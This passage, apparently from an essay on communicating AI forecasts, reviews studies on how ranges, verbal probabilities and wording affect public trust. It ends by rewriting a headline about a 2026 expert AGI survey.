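Giving a range barely affected trust in the number, and its effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero. A vague caveat lowered trust more, perhaps because readers had to guess how wrong the number might be. Words such as "estimated" or "around" didn't lower trust, but they didn't make the figure seem less certain either. Writing in a headline that experts expect AGI in "an estimated 24 years" will probably give readers the same false sense of precision as leaving out "estimated".

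The result also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, 1,531 readers of a BBC News article about unemployment saw the rate with or without a range, then answered questions. Those who saw the range recognised that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

These were all facts about the past or present, whereas an AI forecast is about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of claim with 2,309 people in the UK in May 2020. Some read an estimate of current daily deaths from COVID-19, and others read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the following week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 deaths to the forecast did not significantly lower trust in it or in the people who made it. A vague caveat again lowered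 trust in the number, but not in its source.

This is encouraging for AI forecasters, though they are looking several decades ahead rather than a week. Readers might accept that nobody can know next week's deaths exactly, but conclude from a range of 2039 to 2065 that the experts know nothing. Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths did reduce trust in scientists. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

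Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues note that many studies have found large differences in how people interpret such words. Two readers can agree that "AGI is likely by 2040" even if one takes it to mean a 55% chance and the other 90%. A forecaster who wants to use the word can put the number beside it, as in "likely (about 70%)".

Numbers can mislead too, especially when the chances are small. Bouchard describes a 2023 survey by the institute in which people gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller. Murphy replied that this shows how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, which is a different problem from the wording of the panel's scenarios.

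That survey is a reason to be careful with the 5% chance of extinction that AI researchers often give. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that several differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the figure is fairly stable across wordings. But we don't know what the same researchers would have answered if they had seen lightning odds first. AI Impacts recommends treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

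### Informing and persuading

A communicator who wants to inform people should choose the wording that gives them the most accurate idea of the forecast. Someone trying to persuade them may instead choose the most worrying wording, which could mean giving the most likely year and a countdown without a range. Readers would then expect AGI sooner than the forecaster does, even if every figure were correct.

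No wording is completely neutral, because every forecast has to express time in some format. Communicators can check their motives by asking whether they would keep the same format if the forecast were ten years later. Someone who writes "within four years" when the news is alarming but "in the 2050s" otherwise is choosing words for their effect.

Almost none of these formats have been tested in experiments with readers of AI forecasts. The researchers' survey randomly assigned definitions and ways of asking for dates, which shows how wording changes the forecasts experts give but not how readers respond to them. Menon and Zhang varied the calendar year in a forecast about jobs, but always gave a date. The evidence on delays, daily risks and ranges comes from studies of money, health, the environment and official statistics. Murphy has said the institute is testing different wordings in its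 own panel, which could improve the forecasts but won't show how the public reads them.

An experiment could give people the same AI forecast as a median, a conditional date, a range or a countdown, then ask them how likely they think AGI is by 2040 and how worried they are. Their answers would show which format informs people best and which alarms them most. Researchers would need about 700 people for each format to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, the size van der Bles and colleagues found for ranges.

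### A headline rewritten

A newspaper could easily turn the institute's 2026 results into "Experts predict AGI by 2050". This leaves out the definition, the range and the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century, and it presents a conditional median as a prediction. A more accurate version could read:

> **AI experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%**
>
> A panel of AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute puts the chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance that it won't arrive before 2100. AGI here means AI on the market that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the tasks in every desk-based job, for no more than five times the cost. It counts as having arrived only if most of the panel agree that it exists. The experts last answered in April and May 2026. They may move their forecasts earlier if AI can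 reliably complete eight-hour software tasks well before 2030, and later if progress on such tasks stalls.

The headline is only a few words longer than the original. The percentages are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different experts. The last sentence is inferred from the panel's median date of 2030 for eight-hour software tasks. In a real article, the experts themselves should say what would change their minds. The survey date matters because AI progress appears to have sped up since, so the panel could well predict an earlier arrival in its next forecast.
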